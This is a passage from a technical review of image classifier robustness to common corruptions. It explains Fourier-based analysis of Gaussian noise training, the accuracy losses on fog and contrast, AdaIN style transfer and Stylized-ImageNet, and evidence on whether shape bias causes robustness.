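SNR(f) = A / (MNσ²f²),

where the constant A is larger for pictures with more contrast. A wave with ten times the frequency has a hundredth of the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio reaches 1 at f = √(A/MN)/σ, and beyond that frequency the noise is stronger than the picture. Doubling σ halves this cutoff, so stronger noise hides coarser detail. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, measured the same effect on CIFAR-10 while studying image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. As they added noise, the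 high frequencies were lost first.

A linear model shows how training responds. Suppose the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of wave strengths and trains on squared error. Adding noise to its n training images then has the same effect as ridge regression, which penalises large weights. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) gives the size of the penalty as nσ². If the waves vary independently across images, ridge regression multiplies the weight that each wave would otherwise receive by

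c / (c + σ²) = SNR / (SNR + 1),

where c is the variance of that wave's strength, on a scale where the noise has variance σ². A wave with a signal-to-noise ratio of 9 keeps 90% of its weight, one with a ratio of 1 keeps half, and one with a ratio of 1/9 keeps a tenth. Image classifiers are not linear, but the same logic should apply to them. Where noise swamps a cue, relying on the cue adds more error than it removes.

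### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues build each heat map from single waves. Let U(i, j) be a grid of real numbers, the same size as the image, whose Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at the frequency (i, j) and its mirror image (−i, −j). It takes both entries to make a wave with real pixel values. The grid has length 1, meaning that its squared values sum to 1. For each test image X, the program computes

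X̃ = X + r · v · U(i, j),

where r is +1 or −1 at random and v sets the strength of the wave. It does this separately for each colour channel. The network's error rate on the altered images gives the colour of one cell in the chart, and the program repeats the process for every frequency.

The lowest frequency is at the centre of the chart. Cells farther out represent more closely spaced stripes, and a cell's direction from the centre is the direction in which its stripes alternate. Blue marks few errors, and yellow and red mark many. For example, a small blue patch at the centre surrounded by red means the network copes with broad gradients of light but makes many errors on images with added fine stripes.

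Every cell uses the same strength v, but real corruptions put very different amounts of energy into different frequencies. A heat map also measures how much an added wave disturbs the network, which is not quite the same as how much the network uses that frequency in ordinary pictures.

Researchers still use these maps, sometimes in condensed form. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) averages the drop in performance over all cells to get a single score for each model. This average reflects little about the lowest frequencies, because the central 3-by-3 square of a CIFAR-10 map contains only 9 of the 1,024 cells.

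### What changes after noise training

Yin and colleagues compared three Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one trained with Gaussian noise added to every image. They drew a new noise level σ between 0 and 0.1 at each training step. The heat maps used waves with v = 4, which change a typical pixel by about an eighth of the full brightness range.

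The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but made the networks somewhat worse at the lowest ones. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern after Gaussian noise training. On ImageNet, a single wave that changed a typical pixel by only about 7% of the brightness range could push accuracy below 30%.

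Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *PDA*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG16. Their ImageNet result was less clear. An AlexNet trained with noise of σ = 0.4 improved little at high frequencies, and they suggest that it may have needed stronger noise. Its error on blurred images also rose from 67% to 93%. Blur removes fine detail, so a network that had merely stopped using fine detail should not have become so much worse on blurred images. Yin and colleagues saw no comparable rise with a ResNet-50. Such strong noise may have made the AlexNet worse overall, since its error on clean images rose too.

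#### Noise limited to a band of frequencies

A heat map shows the effect of one wave at a time. To test many together, Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise to keep only a square block of low or high frequencies, rescaled it to a fixed length of 8, and added it to CIFAR-10 test images. When the noise contained only the central 3-by-3 block of low frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. With high-frequency noise, those two networks did far better than the ordinary one.

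#### Networks that receive filtered images

The experiments so far show that noise training changes sensitivity in the expected way, but they don't show that this change causes the gains and losses on real corruptions. To test this, Yin and colleagues placed a fixed filter in front of a network, so that the network received only part of each image's spectrum in both training and testing. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter kept the central 15-by-15 block of frequencies, and the high-pass filter removed only a few of the lowest frequencies.

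| CIFAR-10-C accuracy (Yin and colleagues) | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Low-pass input | High-pass input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96% | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% | 54% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 60% | 36% |
| JPEG compression | 80% | 91% | 84% | 64% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 92% | 62% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 88% | 47% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
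| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% | 78% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 83% | 68% |

The low-pass network has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the noise-trained one, although it never trained on noise. It gains accuracy on noise, pixelation and blur and loses accuracy on fog and contrast. The high-pass network does worse than the ordinary network on everything, but it loses only 2 points on fog, compared with 14 on shot noise. On ImageNet, high-pass filtering raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%. These comparisons are the best evidence for the frequency account because the networks differ only in which frequencies are available to them.

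The same figures also show that noise training does more than discard fine detail. On ImageNet, the low-pass filter kept a 45-by-45 block of the 224-by-224 frequencies, which removed about 96% of the energy of Gaussian noise but raised accuracy on that noise only from 45% to 49%. Noise training raised it to 70%, so the noise-trained network must also have learned to tolerate noise in the frequencies it still uses. On most kinds of blur, however, the low-pass network did better than the noise-trained one.

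#### Predicting the gain from a corruption's spectrum

Yin and colleagues then asked whether a corruption's spectrum predicts how much noise training will help with it. For a corruption C, they took the change it makes to an image, C(X) − X, and computed the share of that change's energy in the high frequencies:

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

where H is a filter that keeps the highest 27-by-27 block of frequencies. They averaged this share over all test images and severities. Gaussian noise itself would score about 71%, since its energy is spread evenly and the block covers 729 of the 1,024 frequencies. Most blurs also have a high share, because the change they make consists of the detail they remove. Fog and contrast have a low share.

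Across the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the change in accuracy after noise training rose with the share of each corruption that lies at high frequencies. The same was true of adversarial training and low-pass filtering. The relation is loose, though. Motion blur is a blur like the others, but noise training lowered accuracy on it by four points.

### The cost on fog and contrast

Noise training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but barely changed the mCE, because of the losses on fog and contrast. The mCE averages the network's error on each corruption as a percentage of the ordinary network's error. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points on shot noise and fell by about the same amount on contrast, but the ordinary network misclassified 32% of the images with shot noise and only 18% of those with low contrast. The noise-trained network's relative error was therefore 24% on shot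 noise and 242% on contrast, which are 76 points below and 142 points above the reference value of 100. The mCE over the 13 corruptions other than fog and contrast would be about 73.

Average accuracy is the natural choice if all 15 corruptions are equally common in use. The mCE is more useful for finding new weaknesses that don't show up in the average.

The losses are greatest when the corruption is severe. Ford and colleagues trained a similar CIFAR-10 network with noise of up to σ = 0.1. Its accuracy was 91% on the mildest contrast reduction, compared with 95% for ordinary training. On the most severe contrast reduction, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 86% for ordinary training.

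On ImageNet, noise training reduces accuracy on foggy images by much more than the published test files show. When Ford and colleagues applied the most severe fog to images in memory, without saving them as JPEGs, noise training lowered InceptionV3's accuracy from 51% to 40%. On ImageNet-C's JPEG files, it lowered accuracy only from 43% to 40%. The drop was smaller because JPEG compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by eight points and left the noise-trained network's unchanged.

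The size of the trade-off also depends on how researchers add the noise. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean and did better than Ford and colleagues on contrast but not on fog. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer without labels and added noise only inside one random square of each picture. Accuracy rose from 22% to 49% on Gaussian noise and by about two points each on fog and contrast, but fell by one to two points on defocus and Gaussian blur. Fine detail probably remained useful during training because most of each picture stayed clean.

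More varied augmentation can avoid most of the trade-off. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen by an automatic search for clean accuracy. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark includes both. The network trained with this version reached 95% accuracy on both fog and contrast, averaged 86% over all corruptions, and did worse than the ordinary network only on pixelation. It also did worse at some frequencies on the heat map.

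### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency content decided everything, training on low-frequency noise should protect against low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues tested this with what they call fog noise. They measured how strongly the fog corruption typically changes each wave, then generated random noise with the same average strength at each frequency:

fog noise = Σ over (i, j) of z(i, j) · U(i, j), with z(i, j) drawn from N(0, σ(i, j)²),

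where σ(i, j) is set to match fog. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise and tested it on real fog.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, and at the most severe it fell from 74% to 46%. This happened even though the training had reduced the low-frequency errors on the network's heat map. A better heat map therefore does not guarantee better accuracy on a real corruption in the same frequency range.

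Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry fine detail, with little loss of accuracy. It can't do the same with low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, because it loses far more accuracy without them. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that strong low-frequency noise destroys the normal statistics of a photograph, so the network trains on pictures unlike any it will be tested on.

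A simpler problem is that a spectrum leaves out most of what a corruption does. Fog lightens a scene and washes out its contrast, whereas fog noise darkens as often as it lightens and leaves the original contrast in place. Fog is also only approximately low-frequency. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) plots fog's spectrum on a logarithmic scale because the high-frequency part would be invisible on the linear scale that Yin and colleagues used.

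The contrast corruption makes the problem easy to see. Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness μ:

C(X) = μ + k(X − μ), with k between 0 and 1,

so the change is C(X) − X = −(1 − k)(X − μ). Apart from its sign and size, this is the picture itself without its average brightness. Contrast reduction counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs are mostly low-frequency. It weakens every wave, coarse or fine, by the same factor k.

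One plausible reason noise-trained networks do so badly on low-contrast pictures is that noise training teaches them to disregard faint variation, and in these pictures all the variation is faint. Ford and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, although they did not test it. At the second-mildest level of contrast reduction, accuracy was 94% after ordinary training, 77% after training with noise of up to σ = 0.1 and 51% with noise of up to σ = 0.4. The network trained with noise of up to σ = 0.4 was also much less accurate in general, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, part of the apparent trade-off between frequencies is a trade-off between strong and weak signals.

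### Vision transformers fine-tuned on blur or noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, looked for the trade-off in a larger, more modern network, a vision transformer pretrained on millions of photographs. They fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, which are ordinary corruptions and not adversarial perturbations, despite the paper's title. Fine-tuning on blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 65% to as much as 75%, and fine-tuning on noise likewise helped with noise. Neither kind of fine-tuning had much effect on the other corruption or on clean images.

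Fine-tuning on noise neither improved nor worsened performance on blurred images, which fits the 2019 account poorly. Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption, presumably because it leaves low frequencies behind, and in that case performance should have worsened. Yin and colleagues class most blurs as high-frequency, which would predict an improvement. But the fine-tuning was brief, the tests used only 1,000 images, and the corruptions did not include fog and contrast, where the losses in 2019 were largest. A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

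Gao and colleagues also applied the final classification step to the output of each earlier layer, to see where the correct answer first appeared. After fine-tuning, it appeared in an earlier layer, and this shift was clearer for blur than for noise. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a small number of active features from a large set, and compared the features of each image with those of its blurred copy. The similarity was almost the same before and after fine-tuning on blur, which suggests that the network became better at using features it already had rather than switching to new, low-frequency ones. The published comparison covers only blur, so such a switch remains possible after noise training.

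### Does relying on low frequencies make a network robust?

Even when a robust network relies more on low frequencies, that reliance may not be the cause of its robustness. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity. These networks withstand adversarial attacks better than ordinary ones, and a popular explanation is that they rely more on low frequencies.

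Shao and colleagues measured reliance by computing adversarial perturbations for each network and examining their spectra. They assumed that a perturbation with limited energy concentrates at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Yin and colleagues had earlier found that perturbations computed for an ordinary network spread over all frequencies, while those for an adversarially trained network concentrate at low ones. The brain-matched networks were more sensitive than an ordinary network to waves with fewer than 3.5 cycles across the image and to a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles, which earlier work had identified as critical for human object recognition. Both shifts correlated strongly with robustness (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.98).

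Shao and colleagues then produced the shifts directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes and, in 30% or 50% of the training images, scrambled the phases of all waves outside a chosen band. This leaves every amplitude unchanged but destroys the shapes those waves form, so only the chosen band remains informative. The networks came to rely more on that band. Favouring the middle band made them less robust to attack, despite the correlation of 0.98, and favouring both bands together also reduced robustness. Favouring low frequencies helped slightly at best, even though it shifted reliance much further than brain matching had.

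The study concerns adversarial attacks on brain-matched networks, so it does not overturn the finding that noise training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast. It does weaken the inference that a network is robust because it relies on low frequencies. The low-pass networks of 2019 had already given similar evidence for noise. On ImageNet, removing nearly all of the noise energy brought only about 4 of the 25 points that noise training gained.

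## What does training on stylized images involve, and what does it gain?

Noise training hides fine detail, and stylization replaces it with the texture of another picture, usually a painting. A stylized photo of a cat keeps the cat's outline and pose, but the fur may have the brushstrokes of a seascape. A classifier trained on such images can't rely on fur to recognise cats, because the texture is no longer related to the label.

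### Adaptive instance normalization

Early style transfer adjusted the pixels of each picture step by step, which took about 14 seconds for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) introduced AdaIN, which takes about 0.03 seconds. At those speeds, one graphics processor would need more than six months to stylize ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs with the older method and about nine hours with AdaIN.

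AdaIN relies on an earlier finding that simple statistics of a network's channels capture the style of a picture. A channel's average over all positions, for example, measures how common its pattern is, regardless of where it occurs. The first layers of VGG-19, a network already trained on ImageNet, encode both the photograph and the style picture as feature maps. The program then gives each of the photograph's channels the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the style picture:

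AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y),

where x is a channel of the photograph, y is the matching channel of the style picture, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all positions in the channel.

Suppose a channel has only four positions, with values 1, 7, 9 and 15 in the photograph. Their mean is 8 and their standard deviation is 5, so subtracting 8 and dividing by 5 gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If the painting's channel has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, multiplying by 10 and adding 20 gives the new values 6, 18, 22 and 34. The channel now has the painting's mean and standard deviation, but its highest and lowest values are still in the same positions, which is why the layout of the photograph survives.

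A second network, the decoder, turns the altered feature map back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained it on about 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. Its loss penalises images whose features differ from the altered feature map, or whose channel statistics differ from the painting's. A setting α determines how the original and altered feature maps are blended before decoding, from α = 0, which roughly reproduces the photograph, to α = 1, which stylizes it fully.

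### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, applied AdaIN at full strength to every ImageNet photograph. They drew the styles at random from 79,434 paintings and stylized each photograph once. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, is fixed and the same size as ImageNet.

To check that stylization removes useful texture, they tested BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that classify an image from small patches and cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but only 10.0% of stylized images when trained and tested on those. The same change lowered a full ResNet-50's score from 92.9% to 79.0%. After stylization, small patches evidently contain little information about the class, while larger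 structures still contain a lot.

Geirhos and colleagues then compared four ways of training a ResNet-50:

| Training (Geirhos and colleagues) | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized images only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary images again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on stylized images alone lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, even though that network, like the two below it, started from one already trained on ordinary photographs. Adding the ordinary images recovered most of the loss, and another 60 epochs on them raised accuracy to 0.6 points above the starting point. That gain is weak evidence for stylization because the ordinary network had far less training in total.

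The results are more impressive for object detection, where the network had to draw boxes around objects in the Pascal VOC photographs. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one enough. The network trained only on stylized images matched the ordinary one, despite being much worse at classification. Training on both kinds of image raised the score by 3.3 points, and the extra epochs on ordinary images added another 1.1. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that attention to shape helps because the boxes follow the outlines of objects.

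On ImageNet-C, training on both kinds of image lowered the mCE by 7.4 points, but the extra epochs on ordinary images reversed more than half of that improvement. The network with the best clean accuracy was therefore not the most robust. Training on both reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast, on which noise training often increases the error. The error rose slightly on the other two, zoom blur and brightness.

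Networks trained only on stylized images handle blur poorly. In a separate set of tests, such a network did better than one trained on ordinary photographs on almost every distortion, including noise and low contrast, but did worse on low-pass filtered images, which lack fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies and that the network learns to depend on sharp edges. On ImageNet-C's defocus blur, the error relative to AlexNet was 75 with ordinary photographs, 89 with stylized images alone, and 70 with both.

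Training on stylized images may improve robustness partly because the images are noisy, so that it works like training on added noise. *Increasing Robustness with Painting-by-Numbers* (2020) applied the same technique to street scenes and found the results quite noisy. This would help explain the gains on noise in ImageNet-C, but hardly the gain on contrast. The usual explanation is that stylized images make networks rely on shape. In tests where shape and texture point to different classes, the share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81% after training on stylized images alone.

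### Taking styles from other photographs

Chun and Park (2021), in *StyleAugment*, identify two drawbacks of Stylized-ImageNet. Paintings differ so much from photographs that the stylized images often lose some of their content, and each photograph keeps the same style throughout training. Their method, StyleAugment, instead takes styles from other photographs in the current batch. At each training step, it shuffles the batch, uses AdaIN to give every image the style of another, and trains on the originals and the stylized copies together. Each stylized copy keeps the label of the image that supplies its content, so a dog with the pattern of a butterfly's wings is still labeled a dog.

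A ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with about 54,600 training images in nine broad classes. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 54.2% after ordinary training, 61.1% with Stylized-ImageNet and 65.3% with StyleAugment. Clean accuracy was 90.8%, 88.4% and 93.8%, respectively. StyleAugment did better on both measures, but the comparison doesn't show whether this is because it applies new styles throughout training or because it takes them from photographs.

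In another experiment, they replaced the AdaIN networks with a photorealistic method that preserves edges and mainly transfers colour and light. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 94.1%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 65.3% to 57.0%, not far above the result of ordinary training. Most of the gain in robustness therefore seems to depend on changing texture as well as colour.

On the full ImageNet, StyleAugment raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from 36.2% to 43.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 73.8%. It is hard to say how much of these changes is due to stylization, because Chun and Park compared their network with a standard pretrained one but trained theirs with a different optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters. Switching StyleAugment to that optimizer raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7.2 points on ImageNet-9, about as much as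 the full gain on ImageNet, but by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10-C.

### Stylizing synthetic images

The strongest recent results come from Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They combine stylization with synthetic images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. These images usually contain recognisable objects, but their textures can be subtly wrong. Siedel and colleagues expected stylization to replace the flawed textures and keep the shapes.

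About half of the images in each epoch are synthetic, drawn from a stock of one million. The program gives a random share of the images the style of one of 1,000 paintings, with a new choice each time. Small pictures stylize poorly, so the program enlarges them to 224 pixels before stylizing them and shrinks them afterwards. Most images also go through TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation, such as a rotation or a colour change, at a random strength.

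Siedel and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with every combination of the three ingredients. TinyImageNet contains small pictures in 200 classes, and TinyImageNet-C is its corrupted version.

| Training (Siedel and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
| Synthetic images | 80.3% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 33.7% |
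| Stylization | 78.9% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 39.4% |
| Synthetic and stylization | 81.3% | 63.7% | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| Synthetic and TrivialAugment | 82.3% | 67.1% | 73.7% | 45.6% |
| Stylization and TrivialAugment | 82.1% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 44.4% |
| All three | 82.4% | 71.6% | 73.1% | 48.0% |

Stylization alone added more than 13 points on CIFAR-100-C and, unlike in the ImageNet experiments, slightly improved clean accuracy. Enlarging the images first may partly explain why the gain is so much bigger than StyleAugment's on CIFAR-10-C. TrivialAugment alone did better and takes much less compute. Adding stylization to TrivialAugment gained another four to five points, so the two must protect against partly different corruptions.

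Synthetic images contributed less to robustness on CIFAR-100-C. Their effect also overlaps with stylization's, since combining the two improved robustness by less than the sum of their separate gains on both corrupted test sets.

Siedel and colleagues trained for longer and, on the CIFAR sets, added some augmentations. They report 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C, though their detailed results list 50.15% for TinyImageNet-C. The previous leading method on the CIFAR sets was NoisyMix, which combines AugMix, noise, blended images and a consistency loss. In their comparison, NoisyMix scored 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3% after equally long training.

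Much of the roughly nine-point lead on TinyImageNet-C comes from extra data. The generator that made the synthetic images was trained on ImageNet, which has far more photographs than TinyImageNet, and synthetic images alone raised clean accuracy on TinyImageNet by 11 points. NoisyMix used no synthetic images. The advantage from extra data was much smaller on the CIFAR sets, where the lead is one to two points.

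The results also cast doubt on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of image quality that compares the feature statistics of synthetic images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better. Stylizing half of the synthetic CIFAR-100 images raised the FID from 3.3 to 13.1, yet accuracy on corrupted images peaked at about that share, so unrealistic images can evidently be good training material. On CIFAR, the best settings stylized a larger share of the synthetic images than of the originals. This fits the idea that stylization repairs flawed textures, but Siedel and colleagues did not test this directly.

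Stylization also helped a vision transformer that had already been trained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, its accuracy on corrupted images was 54.6% with ordinary training, 57.7% with a combination of TrivialAugment, noise and random erasing (blanking out a rectangle), and 62.0% with the full method. Its accuracies on clean images were within a point of one another. The main drawback is that stylizing images during training made each epoch about 2.7 times as long.

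### Which augmentations combine well with stylization

TrivialAugment is the clearest example of an augmentation that works well with stylization. For original images, it worked best when applied on top of stylization, but for synthetic CIFAR images, applying only one of the two to each image preserved more clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues found that noise and stylized images together also worked better than either alone.

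Siedel and colleagues added further augmentations to their full method, with mixed results. Random erasing and noise together raised accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10-C and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100-C but lowered it by 0.8 points on TinyImageNet-C. Noise added to the feature maps made little difference. Each figure comes from the best of three runs, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

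Mixup and CutMix, two popular augmentations that combine images and their labels, did not work well with stylization. Mixup blends two whole images, while CutMix pastes part of one into the other. Adding both to stylization lowered accuracy on all three corrupted test sets, by up to 2.7 points, and on clean images. Chun and Park also saw accuracy fall, from 65.3% to 62.0% on corrupted ImageNet-9 images, when they gave each stylized image a mixture of the labels of its content and style pictures. They suggest that mixed labels encourage the network to use the borrowed texture as a cue. This can't fully explain the drop with Mixup and CutMix, because the paintings Siedel and colleagues used had no labels.

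AugMix's consistency loss did not help much either. It changed accuracy by +0.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, −0.8 on CIFAR-100-C and −2.9 on TinyImageNet-C.

### Stylizing parts of an image

Stylizing a whole picture can destroy details that identify the object, so some researchers stylize only part of it. In *Texture-Aware Strategies for Subregion Style Transfer Augmentation*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stylize one rectangle chosen at random and another where brightness varies most from pixel to pixel, reasoning that stylizing a blank area such as sky achieves little. They trained a ResNet-50 on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Test accuracy was 76.1% without stylization, 79.2% with randomly placed regions and 81.7% with their method, although both versions stylized about 40% of the image area. They claim that their method improves robustness, but they tested it only on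 ordinary images, so the gain may reflect less memorising of a small training set.

In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025), Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues studied semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They scattered random points over each training image, divided it into cells according to the nearest point, and gave each cell the style of a different painting. Object outlines stay where they were, so the pixel labels remain correct, but texture now changes abruptly in places unrelated to the objects.

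They trained two networks from scratch on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. The score, mIoU, is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over classes. On ordinary images, DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, scored 74.4% after ordinary training, 63.4% after training on images with all 16 cells stylized, and 71.1% when only about half of the cells were stylized.

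The robustness tests used contrast changes, noise, filtering and scrambled phases. Relative robustness, the average mIoU on these corrupted images as a percentage of mIoU on ordinary images, rose from 27.1% to 53.9% with 16 stylized cells. Part of the rise comes from lower mIoU on ordinary images, but the average on corrupted images still rose from about 20% to 34%. Stylizing half of the cells kept most of the gain in relative robustness and reduced mIoU on ordinary images much less. As with Stylized-ImageNet, blur was a weak point, and partial stylization gave DeepLabV3+ almost no protection against it.

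The best number of styles depended on the network. With a single style for the whole image, DeepLabV3+ was hardly more robust than after ordinary training. SegFormer, a transformer, did best with one or four styles. Using four raised its relative robustness from 32.5 to 57.8 but lowered its score on ordinary images from 67.8% to 58.1%.

The drop in score also varied by class. On PASCAL Context, a more varied set of indoor and outdoor photographs, stylizing each image with one painting lowered DeepLabV3+'s overall score from 52.3% to 39.9%. The score for sheep fell from 54% to 33%, while the score for bicycles fell only from 55% to 53%. Hamscher and colleagues suggest that the network relies heavily on texture to recognise sheep and has difficulty learning their shape.

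## Are stylized images helpful because they make models rely on shape?

The usual explanation for the gains from stylized images comes from Geirhos and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Networks trained on ordinary photographs recognise objects mainly by their texture.
2. Corruptions such as noise damage texture but leave shape largely intact.
3. Training on stylized images makes a network rely on shape instead.
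4. The network becomes more robust because it relies on shape.

Researchers call the first step the texture hypothesis. It went against the common view that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects. The last step matters most in practice because, if it is true, any training that makes a network rely more on shape, including but not limited to stylization, should also protect it against corruptions.

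### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by showing people and networks black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than the people, but they had trained on photographs, so they might have failed only because such images were unfamiliar. The cue-conflict test avoids this problem by using images that look more like photographs but have two possible answers, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

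The test uses 16 everyday categories. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, which showed either patches of fur or skin or many copies of one object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that four ordinary networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer to produce 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which leaves 1,200 images with conflicting shape and texture. The style transfer method was older than AdaIN, the method used to make Stylized-ImageNet, so a network trained on stylized images could not succeed just by having learned AdaIN's artifacts.

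Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks chose from the same 16 categories. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

which ignores every answer that matches neither cue. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among the ordinary networks it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. After training on stylized images alone, ResNet-50 reached 81%.

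### Does a higher shape bias make a network more robust?

Two of these networks fit poorly with the claim that relying on shape makes models more robust. AlexNet has almost twice the shape bias of ResNet-50 but makes more errors on corrupted images. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images had a shape bias of 81% but a slightly worse mCE than the ordinary ResNet-50. Neither case is conclusive, because AlexNet has a different design and the stylized-only network was much less accurate on clean images. A fair test would compare networks with the same design and similar clean accuracy but different shape biases.

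Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues ran such a test in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021). They trained ResNet-18 networks on about 26,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes. Besides stylized photographs, they used edge maps, which are white outlines on black that another network had extracted from the photographs. An edge map keeps much of an object's shape but removes all its texture. They also stylized the edge maps with paintings and blended the results half and half with the original photographs.

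Each network except the ordinary one trained for 75 epochs on its special images, then for 75 more on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% clean accuracy. The table shows their answers on the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belonged to the 20 classes, and their average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The shape bias is calculated from the two counts.

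| Training (Mummadi and colleagues) | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

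Training on edge maps raised the shape bias from 22% to 75%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by almost three points. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias, after the ordinary network.

Mummadi and colleagues rank the networks by their number of shape answers, which puts the network trained on edge maps ahead of the one trained on stylized photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order because the network trained on stylized photographs gave only two texture answers. Robustness doesn't follow shape bias on either measure. The network trained on edge maps and then on stylized photographs has almost the same ratio as the one trained on stylized photographs alone, but is six points less accurate on corrupted images.

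A second test suggests that the network trained on edge maps also relied heavily on shape when classifying photographs. Mummadi and colleagues cut ordinary photographs into a grid of 16 pieces and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape but preserves the texture within each piece. On photographs that the networks had classified correctly when whole, shuffling reduced accuracy to 67% for the network with ordinary training, 38% for the one trained on stylized photographs and 34% for the one trained on edge maps.

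Edge maps may, however, teach networks to rely on fragile shape cues, since noise adds false edges and blur removes real ones. If so, relying on other kinds of shape cues could still improve robustness, but this would not support the general claim that a higher shape bias makes a network more robust.

Training on edge maps also lowered accuracy on corrupted images in four other networks, including ResNet-50, by 0.5 to 7 points. With 200 classes, adding edge maps to stylized photographs made the network answer by shape more often but reduced its accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%, still above the 35.8% from ordinary training.

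#### Variety of appearance as the alternative

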